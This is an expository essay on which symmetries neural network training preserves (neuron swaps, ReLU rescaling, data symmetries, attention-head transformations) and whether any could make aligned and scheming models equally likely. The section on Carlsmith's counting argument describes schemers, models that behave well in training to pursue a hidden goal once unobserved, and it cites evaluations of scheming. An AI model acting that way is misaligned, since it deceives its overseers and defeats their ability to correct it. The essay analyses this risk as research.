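# Symmetries that training preserves, and whether any could swap an aligned goal for a scheming one

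## Why does it matter whether training has symmetries?

A symmetry is a reversible transformation that leaves some stated thing unchanged. A quarter turn leaves the outline of a square unchanged, and so does a reflection in its diagonal. Neural networks, the kind of software behind most current AI systems, also have symmetries, and under certain conditions training preserves a symmetry through to the finished network. Researchers mostly study this to understand how networks learn, but it also bears on how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only because good behavior serves some other goal. Some AI safety researchers think this is fairly likely because a great many goals would lead a model to behave that way. Their argument relies on counting goals, but a count yields probabilities only if something makes the counted possibilities equally likely, which a symmetry of training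 could in principle do.

### Weights, loss and the seed

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of sorting photographs of cats and dogs. A color picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the network must turn into a 1 for a cat or a 0 for a dog. People choose the form of the function (the architecture), and a computer then searches for weights that make it fit a set of labeled pictures. Hanada sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a straight line to points on a graph.

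The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and training consists of changing the weights to bring it down. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. This list of rates is the gradient, and the computer moves all the weights a little way against it:

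θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step length. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the data, so the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD.

Initialization sets the weights that the first training step starts from, normally by drawing random numbers. The initial weights and the random order of the data together make up the seed of a run. Two runs that differ only in the seed will usually end with different weights.

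A low loss constrains a network's answers on the training data and little else. Hanada warns that a network may simply memorize its training examples, which is why developers test it on held-out data. But held-out data usually resemble the training data. Two networks with the same low loss can behave quite differently on off-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain.

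### Schemers and the counting argument

The worry about scheming concerns this freedom. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to a different goal, which it pursues when it expects to succeed. The term owes much of its currency to Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether ordinary training methods would produce such models. Carlsmith's own definition is a little narrower, since it requires that the model seek high reward in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. ("Reward" there covers any training signal, including an ordinary loss.)

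Carlsmith borrows an example from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train a robot to go to location A, but its long-term goal is to be at location B. If it went to B during training, the updates to its weights would change that goal. So it goes to A until the updates stop, then goes to B.

In 2023 this was hypothetical, and Carlsmith knew of no case in which scheming had arisen naturally. Testers have since found related behavior. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running list of its assessments of new models, includes a December 2024 finding that OpenAI's o1 could scheme in a basic way, though the goal in that case came from the text the model was given rather than from training. In July 2026 Apollo Research found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

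An aligned model has the goal its developers intended, both in training and outside it. In the example, an aligned robot would want to be at A. During training it would do exactly what the scheming robot does, and both would have the same loss.

Many models would be neither aligned nor scheming. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model might come to want reward for its own sake, or to want gold objects in general, because coins were the only gold objects it encountered. Carlsmith treats these as separate classes. The class closest to an aligned model is Carlsmith's "training saint", which wants exactly what training rewards. A training saint is aligned only if the developers rewarded what they wanted.

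The counting argument starts from these classes and considers only models that do well in training. As Carlsmith lays it out, the non-schemers among them need fairly specific goals. A training saint has to value gold coins, a reward seeker has to value reward, and a model with a slightly wrong goal has to value something closely correlated with gold coins. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips over all time, staples, or happiness, if it concludes that behaving well now serves that goal. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

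The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of goals, which may be false. Carlsmith is unsure about this assumption, and estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that ordinary training would produce a schemer if the model were goal-directed, somewhat above human level, and aware of its situation.

The last step, from "more" to "probably", is the one that matters here. Carlsmith calls the version that takes this step directly the strict counting argument, and does not fully trust it. The most natural reading assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model that does well. But schemers differ from other models in ways that might affect which models SGD selects. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith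 relies more on a "hazy" version, which holds that because there are so many different routes to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good reason to think training would avoid it. Critics dispute that even this weaker conclusion follows.

### What makes possibilities equally likely

In *Problems for Probability*, Norton distinguishes two sources of equal probabilities. One is a physical mechanism that works the same way for each outcome, as in the roll of a well-made die. The other is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, you assign alternatives equal probability if you know of no reason to expect one rather than another.

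The principle of indifference can give inconsistent probabilities. Keynes imagines a book whose cover you have not seen. You have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, so the three probabilities add up to one and a half, even though the total cannot exceed one.

Counting the most specific cases does not always give the right probabilities. Norton considers two coins on display and asks how many show heads. There are three possible answers (none, one, two), which suggests a probability of one third for each. But "one head" covers two arrangements, so counting arrangements gives four cases with a probability of one quarter each. Those probabilities are correct if somebody tossed the coins fairly and independently. If a collector laid them out, one head and one tail may be nearly certain,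 because the collector wants to show both sides. The possible arrangements are the same in both situations, so assigning probabilities to them requires knowing the process that placed the coins.

Counting goals has the same difficulty. "Paperclips" could be one goal or a thousand, depending on whether one separates, say, steel paperclips from plastic ones, and the intended goal can be split just as finely. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of goals is not well defined, and that "count" is loose shorthand for a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets too large to count.

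Hairer (2018), in *The maths of randomness*, attributes the equal chances of heads and tails to symmetry. The two sides look different to us, but the difference doesn't affect the mechanics of the spinning coin. The outcomes are equally likely because of how the coin is built and thrown, whatever anyone believes about it. North (2010), in *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability*, likewise argues that inferences from symmetry to probability succeed for empirical reasons, and that an a priori principle of indifference does not explain their success.

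The coin's own symmetry is not quite enough, however. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, point out that a coin that never turns over ends up as it started, and that a coin that wobbles through the air like a Frisbee tends to land with its starting side up. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, measured the effect. They had 48 people flip coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times. The coins came up heads 50.0 percent of the time, but they landed on the side they had started from 50.8 percent of the time. (One participant managed 60.1 percent over 2,800 flips.)

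Both figures can be true at once, and the arithmetic is worth following. A coin that starts heads up lands heads with probability 0.508. If its two sides are physically alike, a coin that starts tails up lands tails with that same probability, and so lands heads with probability 0.492. Someone who always starts with heads up will therefore get heads 50.8 percent of the time from a perfectly symmetrical coin. Someone who picks the starting side at random will get heads with probability

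½ × 0.508 + ½ × 0.492 = 0.5.

The bias cancels whatever its size.

In training, the initialization corresponds to the starting side, and gradient descent corresponds to the toss. Suppose some transformation exchanges two possible results of training. If the initialization gives matching starting points the same probability, and gradient descent preserves the exchange throughout training (which is provable for some transformations), then the two results are equally likely. Carlsmith's doubt about Bob's taste in food would not apply to that pair of results, because any other bias in SGD would affect both equally.

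### Two neurons that change places

The simplest such transformation needs a network with only two neurons, the units that do a network's intermediate calculations. Let the network take a single number x and compute

f(x) = v₁ s(w₁x) + v₂ s(w₂x).

Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight w, applies a fixed function s, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight v. Suppose s is ReLU, a common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Now suppose we reorder the neurons and move each one's weights with it.

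| | Neuron 1 (w, v) | Neuron 2 (w, v) | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | −1, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Swapped | −1, 5 | 2, 3 | 6 | 5 |

The two rows are different lists of weights, but they give the same output for every x because two terms have the same sum in either order. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, uses a swap like this as its opening example.

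A *group* is a set of reversible transformations that contains every combination and every inverse of its members. The swap and the transformation that does nothing form a group of two, because swapping twice restores the original. The *orbit* of an item is everything the group's transformations can turn it into, so the orbit of the original weights consists of the two rows of the table. Orbits grow very fast with the size of the network. A layer of ten different neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and each gives a different list of weights for the same function.

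Something is *invariant* if a transformation leaves it unchanged, as the swap leaves the output f(x). A process is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. Applying the function s to each number in a list is equivariant, because reordering the list before applying s gives the same result as reordering it afterwards. At x = 1, for example, the two neurons produce 2 and 0, and after the swap they produce 0 and 2. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) identifies this property as a key step in the general proof. A coin toss is also equivariant, since turning the coin over before an otherwise identical toss makes it land the other way up. *Training* is equivariant if swapping the neurons in the initial weights swaps them in the trained weights.

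The neuron swap cannot turn an aligned model into a schemer, no matter how often training preserves this symmetry. Both members of the orbit give the same output on every input, including off-distribution inputs, so if one goes to B when the updates stop, the other does too. Zhao and colleagues also define looser symmetries, which preserve the loss but may change the outputs. A symmetry that exchanged aligned models with schemers would have to be loose in a similar way. It would have to preserve everything gradient descent responds to but change what the model does once it expects to succeed.

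If training had a symmetry that swapped aligned models with scheming ones, and the initialization shared it, every aligned model would have a scheming counterpart that was exactly as likely to emerge. A larger group of symmetries could give the counting argument more support. If each of its orbits held one aligned model and ninety-nine schemers, training would produce an aligned model one time in a hundred, matching the aligned models' share of the count. But if every symmetry of training leaves behavior unchanged, symmetry gives the counting argument no support, and its defenders need another reason to treat the counted models as equally likely.

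## When does training preserve a symmetry?

Training preserves a symmetry if the loss, the optimizer and the initialization all share it. The data and the architecture matter because they determine the loss. We can prove this by showing that a single step of gradient descent preserves the symmetry, then repeating the argument for every later step.

### One step at a time

Let g be a transformation of the weights, and let gθ be the weights it produces from θ. For example, the neuron swap turns θ = (2, 3, −1, 5) into gθ = (−1, 5, 2, 3). The proof assumes that g leaves the loss L unchanged, so L(gθ) = L(θ) for all weights θ. It also assumes that g is *orthogonal*, meaning that g is linear and preserves all distances. Swaps, rotations and reflections are orthogonal, but stretching is not. Because g is orthogonal, its matrix transpose gᵀ undoes it.

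Taking the gradient of both sides of L(gθ) = L(θ) gives gᵀ∇L(gθ) = ∇L(θ), by the chain rule. Applying g to both sides then gives

∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ).

In words, transforming the weights transforms the gradient in the same way. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*. The loss w₁² + w₂² stays the same if you swap the two weights. Its gradient is (2, 4) at (1, 2) and (4, 2) at (2, 1).

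Now write U(θ) for the weights after one step of gradient descent from θ. Then

U(gθ) = gθ − η∇L(gθ) = gθ − ηg∇L(θ) = gU(θ).

So it makes no difference whether we transform the weights before or after the step. The next step starts from gU(θ) instead of U(θ), so the same argument applies to it and every later step. If T(θ₀) is the result of a whole run from initial weights θ₀, then T(gθ₀) = gT(θ₀), which is what it means for training to be equivariant.

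The proof fails without orthogonality. Suppose a network with weights a and b computes abx and has loss (ab − 1)². Multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 changes neither the function nor the loss, but the original and transformed weights compute different functions after one training step. From (1, 2), one step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.6, 1.8), where ab is 1.08. From the transformed weights (4, 0.5), one step with the same η leads to (3.9, −0.3), where ab is −1.17.

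The last step of the proof uses the fact that initial weights are random. Suppose θ₀ and gθ₀ have the same distribution, as they do for the neuron swap when every weight in a layer comes from the same random number generator. Then T(θ₀) has the same distribution as T(gθ₀), which equals gT(θ₀). So g also leaves the distribution of the trained weights unchanged, and because the length of the run was arbitrary, this is true at every point in training. The earlier coin example used the same argument, with a random starting side and an equivariant toss.

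The random batches of stochastic gradient descent don't affect this result for the neuron swap, because the swap leaves the loss on every batch the same. But Piven and colleagues point out that details of the training code can break even this symmetry. Dropout, for example, switches off some neurons during training. If the code always switches off the same ones, training treats those neurons differently from the rest, and only swaps that preserve the pattern remain symmetries. The rule for when to stop training must also have the symmetry.

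### From inputs to weights

The neuron swap changes only the weights. A *data symmetry* is a transformation of inputs, and possibly of their labels, that leaves the training distribution the same. For example, mirroring is a data symmetry of a set of cat and dog photographs if each photograph is as common as its mirror image and has the same label.

Data symmetries affect training because changing an input can have the same effect as changing the weights:

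f(gx; θ) = f(x; g⁻¹θ).

On the left, we transform the input x. On the right, we instead apply the reverse transformation to the weights. For example, if we swap the inputs to a neuron that computes 3x₁ + x₂, it computes 3x₂ + x₁, which is what a neuron with weights 1 and 3 would compute from the original inputs. In a fully connected network, where every first-layer neuron receives every input, the first layer multiplies x by a matrix W. Since W(gx) = (Wg)x, replacing W with Wg has the same effect as transforming the input, and the later layers don't need to change.

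*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) uses a more general version, f(gx; θ) = g f(x; g⁻¹θ), which lets the output change too. For example, if a network draws an outline around the cat, it should mirror the outline when the picture is mirrored.

When the labels stay fixed, a data symmetry turns into a symmetry of the loss. Let ℓ be the loss on one example and E the average over the training distribution. Then

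L(g⁻¹θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; g⁻¹θ), y)] = E[ℓ(f(gx; θ), y)] = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] = L(θ).

The second equality moves the transformation from the weights to the input, and the third holds because gx is as common as x in the data and has the same label.

Unlike the neuron swap, this kind of symmetry can change behavior. The transformed network has the same loss as the original, but it gives each picture the answer that the original gives to that picture's mirror image. If the original recognizes a certain cat only when it faces left, the transformed network recognizes it only when it faces right.

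The architecture also has to allow the transformed weights. Convolutional networks slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across a picture. If the architecture forces some cells of the grid to zero, in a pattern that looks different after a quarter turn, rotating the filter produces weights that the network cannot have. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives an example of this and proves that, for the filter shape it studies, no other way of matching rotations of the picture with changes to the weights fixes the problem.

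### Equivariant algorithms

So far the data have stayed the same while the weights changed. It is often more useful to ask what happens when someone trains on transformed data. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, define an algorithm A as equivariant under a group if, for every transformation g in the group and every data distribution D,

A(D) =ᵈ A(g(D)) ∘ g.

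Here A(D) is the function that training on D produces, and g(D) is the same data with every input transformed and every label kept. The notation ∘ g means we transform the input before applying the function, and =ᵈ means the two sides have the same probability distribution. The equation means that if we transform every training and test input in the same way, we should get the same answers with the same probabilities as without the transformation.

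Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, illustrate this with linear regression. One person fits a linear function to some data. A second person fits the same data but sees everything in a rotated coordinate system. With a single data point x and label y, each step of gradient descent is

w_new = w − ηx(xᵀw − y).

If U is the rotation, the second person has the data point Ux and starts from Uw. The prediction (Ux)ᵀ(Uw) equals xᵀw, because rotating two lists of numbers together does not change their inner product. So both people make the same error, and the second person's new weights are

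Uw − ηUx(xᵀw − y) = Uw_new.

The table works through one step with η = 0.1 and a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a).

| | Data point | Label | Initial weights | Weights after one step | Prediction for a new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.1) | 1.3 at (1, 1) |
| Second person | (−1, 2) | 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1.2) | 1.3 at (−1, 1) |

The quarter turn maps the new input (−1, 1) to (1, 1), so the two people agree about an input that neither trained on.

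In this example the second person had to start from exactly the rotated weights. If both people draw their weights from a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates of equal variance, neither needs to know about the other, since that distribution looks the same in every direction. Their individual runs will differ, but their possible results will have matching probabilities. Other ingredients can still spoil the match. The popular optimizer Adam, for instance, scales the step for each coordinate separately, so its results do not in general rotate with the data, as DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) show in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*

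Li and colleagues prove the general theorem under conditions that correspond to the steps above. For each transformation of the inputs, the architecture must allow a matching change of weights. The update rule must commute with the joint transformation of weights and data, and the distribution of initial weights must be symmetric. They call these conditions "natural and almost necessary".

Training can preserve a symmetry even if the network itself isn't symmetric. Abbe and Boix-Adserà stress that an equivariant *algorithm* is different from an equivariant *architecture*, which builds the symmetry into every function the network can compute. For example, a fully connected network can give unrelated answers to a picture and its rotated copy, yet training it by SGD from Gaussian weights is equivariant under rotations. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process text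 in small pieces called tokens, and their training is equivariant under reordering of the tokens if they have no information about position. Practical language models do have information about word order, which breaks this symmetry.

The definition has a simple corollary. If the data are symmetric, so that g(D) = D, it becomes

A(D) =ᵈ A(D) ∘ g.

So f and f ∘ g are equally likely results of training. More precisely, since any single function usually has probability zero, training is as likely to produce an f with a given property as an f for which f ∘ g has that property. For example, if 30 percent of seeds give a network that mistakes a particular odd-looking cat for a dog, then 30 percent of seeds also give a network that mistakes the cat's mirror image for a dog, though they may not be the same seeds.

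The corollary concerns the whole function, so it holds even if the cat looks like nothing in the training data. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proved a related result for the average output over many seeds, at every point in training and for any input, but only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. The later ensembles paper dropped the infinite-width requirement. Covering off-distribution inputs matters for scheming because schemers and aligned models differ mainly on those inputs.

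### The symmetry belongs to the seeds

A single run usually ends with weights that are not symmetric. Consider a model with one weight and the loss (θ² − 1)², which is the same for θ and −θ. The loss has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step takes a weight of 0.5 to 0.65 and a weight of −0.5 to −0.65. If the initial weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all runs approach 1 and half approach −1. Changing the sign turns each result into the other, so the pair is symmetric even though neither result is symmetric by itself.

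*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* illustrates this with a cloud of networks in training. The symmetry is a reflection in a line. Most networks lie off the line throughout training, but the cloud as a whole stays symmetric.

The exception is a run that starts exactly on the line. In the one-weight example, the gradient at 0 is zero, so a weight that starts there never moves. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) proves that if such a symmetry leaves the weights unchanged, it also leaves the gradient unchanged, so gradient descent keeps the weights on the line. Zhao and colleagues describe the equivalent for data symmetries in two-layer ReLU networks, where the trained weights keep the symmetry of the data if the initial weights have it. Ordinary random initialization almost never produces such symmetric weights.

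*Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a data symmetry usually adds no new conserved quantity, meaning a function of the weights that stays constant during idealized, continuous-time training. For a broad class of classification losses, a finite group of data symmetries adds none from almost any starting point. Squared error can be an exception in some networks.

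Very wide networks are a partial exception, because one network can contain a population of neurons. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) studies how such a population learns functions that depend on a few directions in the input. If the neurons' distribution is symmetric at some point, idealized training on the full data distribution keeps it symmetric. A finite network has only a sample of neurons, which will not be perfectly symmetric, so the proof compares it with an artificial network that contains a copy of each neuron for every transformation in the symmetry group.

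Likewise, a finite collection of trained networks need not be symmetric even when the distribution it is drawn from is, as Piven and colleagues note. Ten runs of the one-weight model could easily give seven positive weights and three negative ones.

### Symmetric populations and lopsided datasets

The corollary requires symmetric data, but real datasets almost never have an exact symmetry. Even if a cat photograph and its mirror image are equally likely, a collection of 10,000 photographs will contain hardly any exact mirror pairs, so the loss on that collection is only roughly symmetric.

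Whether the corollary still holds depends on which choices count as random. If developers collect new data for each run, f and f ∘ g are still equally likely, because a dataset and its mirror image are equally likely draws from a symmetric population. But developers normally fix a dataset and then vary the seed. The particular photographs in that dataset can favor f over f ∘ g, or the reverse, on every run.

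Data augmentation restores the symmetry by adding transformed copies of the examples. Dong and colleagues describe the full version, which includes every example under every transformation in a finite group. Mirroring doubles the dataset, and the four quarter turns quadruple it. This is impossible for an infinite group, such as all rotations, but one can instead apply a random transformation to each example whenever it comes up in training. A single batch will still be lopsided, but its transformed version was just as likely to be drawn. The proof pairs each training run with another that starts from transformed weights and trains on transformed batches. The two runs are equally likely, and their weights stay related by the transformation at every step. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use the same pairing to handle random noise in the updates.

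Without augmentation, we can expect at most approximate symmetry. Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data distributions typically lack exact symmetries, and they leave extending their results to approximate symmetries as an open problem.

The one-weight example suggests why no simple rule covers it. Adding 0.04θ to the loss makes the valley near −1 slightly deeper. It also moves the top of the hump from 0 to about 0.01, so the share of runs that end near −1 rises only from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. But with noise in the updates, a weight may cross the hump many times in a long run and so have more chances to settle in the deeper valley. The same small asymmetry can then move the odds much further from even.

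### Symmetric results from asymmetric starts

If all the ingredients of training share a symmetry, the results of training have that symmetry too. But training can also give symmetric results when some of its ingredients lack the symmetry.

The loss (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² stays the same when the two weights are swapped. The swap changes the starting point (5, 0), yet gradient descent that always starts there, with a reasonable step size, ends at (1, 1), which the swap leaves unchanged. The loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, and has a single lowest point. Dong and colleagues prove more generally that a symmetry of the loss maps best solutions to best solutions, so if there is only one, the symmetry must leave it unchanged.

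Some problems have many best solutions, all of which behave symmetrically. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) analyzes two learning problems in which every lowest-loss solution it considers gives a network with all the symmetries of the data, including those that change labels along with inputs. If training reaches one of these solutions, the network will have these symmetries regardless of its starting weights.

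Training can also preserve a symmetry when the data is asymmetric. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that if an architecture has a built-in symmetry, its gradient updates do not depend on the orientation of each training example. For example, a network with built-in mirror symmetry learns the same thing from photographs of left-facing cats as from those photographs plus their mirror images.

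These examples do not make two different outcomes equally likely. In each, the trained network already behaves symmetrically, so f and f ∘ g are the same function, and if f is aligned, so is f ∘ g.

Dong and colleagues also study whether an asymmetric starting point matters less with more data. In their Bayesian setting, training adjusts a probability distribution over weights, starting from a *prior* distribution that expresses what was plausible before seeing any data. They prove that, for any prior, the best solution's loss exceeds the minimum by at most C/N, where N is the size of the augmented dataset and C depends on the prior. They conclude that an asymmetric prior becomes irrelevant with enough data. That seems right for the loss, but if several solutions share the lowest loss, the bound doesn't determine which one training selects, and the choice could still depend on the prior.

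Li and colleagues' phrase "almost necessary" is consistent with this, because their theorem covers every dataset and every length of training, including zero steps. A lopsided initialization fails at step zero even if its effects later disappear. So in any particular training setup, a broken condition removes the guarantee of equal odds but doesn't show that the odds are unequal.

### Training in stages

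Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning then continues from a saved copy of the resulting weights, called a checkpoint, on a smaller and more selective set of examples.

Fine-tuning on its own does not meet the condition on initialization, because every run starts from the same checkpoint θ and none starts from gθ. Suppose pretraining leaves the one-weight model at 1. Fine-tuning it a hundred times on a similar loss, with small steps and different seeds, will give a hundred weights near 1 and none near −1. Where a larger network ends up similarly depends on where it started. Independently trained networks have their neurons in different orders, which is a problem for systems that learn to generate network weights. Piven and colleagues describe earlier systems that avoided this problem by learning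 from checkpoints with a common base model.

A symmetry can still survive across pretraining seeds. Let T₁ stand for pretraining and T₂ for fine-tuning. If both are equivariant, then

T₂(T₁(gθ₀)) = T₂(gT₁(θ₀)) = gT₂(T₁(θ₀)),

so the whole process is equivariant. The first equality relies on pretraining and the second on fine-tuning, and the proof breaks down if either stage lacks the symmetry. Fine-tuning the one-weight model on the loss (θ − 1)², for example, takes both pretraining results to 1 and erases the symmetry completely. Any selection between stages has to share the symmetry too. If developers pretrain several models and keep the one with the best test score, a lopsided test can favor one member of a symmetric pair.

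Pretraining one model is like tossing a coin once without looking at the result. Before checking, we can still treat the odds as even, but fine-tuning the resulting checkpoint ten times does not toss the coin again. If all ten fine-tuned models behave well, that is weaker evidence about what pretraining tends to produce than ten good results from separate pretraining runs would be.

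## Which weight changes leave the network's behavior unchanged?

The neuron swap is one of many *function-preserving symmetries*, which are weight changes that leave the network's output the same on every possible input. None of them can therefore make an aligned model behave like a schemer. A later section asks whether identical behavior also means an identical goal. Some of these symmetries do change what the network learns from further training. They also multiply the number of weight settings that produce each function, so any counting argument has to account for them.

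### Neurons and attention heads

A hidden neuron contributes

a s(w·x + b)

to the output. Here w is the list of the neuron's incoming weights, b is a constant (the bias), s is the activation function, such as ReLU, and a is the list of outgoing weights. The last three rows of the table concern attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

| Part of the network | Change of weights | Freedom |
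|---|---|---|
| Layer of h neurons | Reorder the neurons, each with its own w, b and a | h! orderings |
| ReLU neuron | (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α) | Any α > 0 |
| Tanh neuron | (w, b, a) → (−w, −b, −a) | Flip or don't flip |
| Layer of H attention heads | Reorder the heads, each with its own matrices | H! orderings |
| Queries and keys of a head | Q → QS, K → K(S⁻¹)ᵀ | Any invertible matrix S |
| Values and outputs of a head | V → VT, O → O(T⁻¹)ᵀ | Any invertible matrix T |

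Reordering works in a layer of any size for the same reason as in the two-neuron example. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both reordering and rescaling neuron by neuron. Rescaling works because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. A neuron with w = 2, b = 0 and a = 3 contributes 6 at x = 1. Rescaling it with α = 4 gives w = 8 and a = 0.75, and it still contributes 6. A negative factor would not work, since ReLU(−2) is 0 rather than −2. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one independent scaling factor for each neuron in a layer, in addition to the h! orderings.

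The tanh activation function satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights and biases, also leaves it unchanged. A layer of ten different tanh neurons has 2¹⁰ patterns of sign flips and 10! orderings, which gives 3,715,891,200 weight settings that compute the same function.

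These cases follow a general rule from Zhao and colleagues. If changing the activation function's input by g has the same effect as changing its output by some g′, then we can apply g to the incoming weights and undo g′ in the outgoing weights. With the activation s(z) = z³, for example, doubling the incoming weights multiplies the neuron's output by eight, so we divide the outgoing weights by eight. With no activation function at all, g can be any invertible matrix, because W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁).

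Attention also contains products of this kind. Let X be a matrix with one row of numbers for each token. An attention head computes

softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ / √d) XVOᵀ,

where Q, K, V and O are weight matrices and d is the width of the head. The rows of XQ are the tokens' queries and the rows of XK are their keys. Each pair of tokens gets a score, which is the inner product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the head uses these to average the tokens' values, XV. Q and K matter only through the product QKᵀ, and

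(QS)(K(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QSS⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

If d is 1, S is a single number, and the change might double every query and halve every key. If d is 128, S has 16,384 adjustable entries. The same reasoning applies to V and O. If a model also transforms the queries and keys before comparing them, such as by rotating them by an amount that depends on word position, S must commute with that transformation, which leaves fewer choices.

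Some language models run faster by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, cover both this design and the standard one. With shared keys, a single S has to serve the whole group of heads. They prove that the changes by S and T are the only function-preserving ones in the neighborhood of a typical setting. (Typical here means that the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QKᵀ.)

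### Is the list complete?

The weights of a network are *identifiable* up to a set of symmetries if any two weight settings that compute the same function differ only by one of those symmetries. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* that mathematicians have settled which symmetries these are for tanh and other S-shaped activations, but have only partial results for ReLU. Kohn and colleagues settle the question for polynomial activations in networks with one hidden layer, and in deeper networks where the polynomial's degree grows from layer to layer.

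For tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering neurons and flipping their signs. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) contains a short proof. It takes two such networks that compute the same function and flips the signs of neurons in the second wherever this makes them match a neuron in the first. Subtracting one network from the other must then give zero. Any unmatched neurons would leave a sum of different tanh curves that cancels everywhere, which is impossible because different tanh curves are linearly independent. So every neuron has a match with the same outgoing weights.

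*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that if two tanh networks of the same architecture agree exactly on a large enough finite set of typical inputs, they agree on all inputs, even if those in the set all lie in one small region. So a schemer and an aligned model of this kind could not give exactly the same outputs throughout such a region. This is a limited obstacle to scheming, because training normally makes outputs close to their targets rather than exactly equal. Earlier work by the same researchers found that when outputs are rounded, the error in reconstructing a network can fall very slowly as the number of samples grows, until that number reaches a threshold that can be exponential in depth.

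ReLU networks lack this rigidity. A neuron that adds 5 ReLU(x − 10) to the output contributes nothing when x is below 10, so setting its outgoing weight to zero changes the output only when x is above 10. If all the training inputs are below 10, this change leaves the training loss the same even though the network now computes a different function.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

Some weight changes that are not in the table can also leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls these hidden symmetries and describes four ways they can arise.

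The simplest is a neuron that never activates. If A and B are the outputs of earlier ReLU neurons, they are never negative, so ReLU(−A − B − 1) is always zero, and small changes to its weights have no effect. A second possibility is a pair of neurons in consecutive layers that are never active together. Take

A = ReLU(x − 1), B = ReLU(1 − x), C = ReLU(B − cA).

When x is above 1, B is zero and C is zero for any positive c. When x is below 1, A is zero, so c multiplies zero. The network therefore computes the same function whether c is 0.5 or 300. Third, a later layer can block everything that some earlier weights contribute. Finally, a layer's outputs may all lie in a flat subset of the space available to them. For example, if two neurons always have equal outputs, shifting some of a later neuron's weight from one to the other changes nothing.

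ReLU neurons can even have a kind of sign flip, with help from a neighbor. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, point out that the inputs to a later layer are never negative, so some of its neurons are always active and behave like linear functions. For any input u that is zero or more,

ReLU(u − 1) + 2 ReLU(u) = ReLU(1 − u) + 3 ReLU(u) − 1.

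The first neuron has reversed direction, and the always-active second neuron and the output bias compensate for the change. At u = 3 both sides equal 8, and at u = 0 both equal 0. Gegenfurtner and colleagues find every equivalent setting for typical weights in a class of networks with two hidden layers, and they give an efficient algorithm for checking whether two settings compute the same function. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not.

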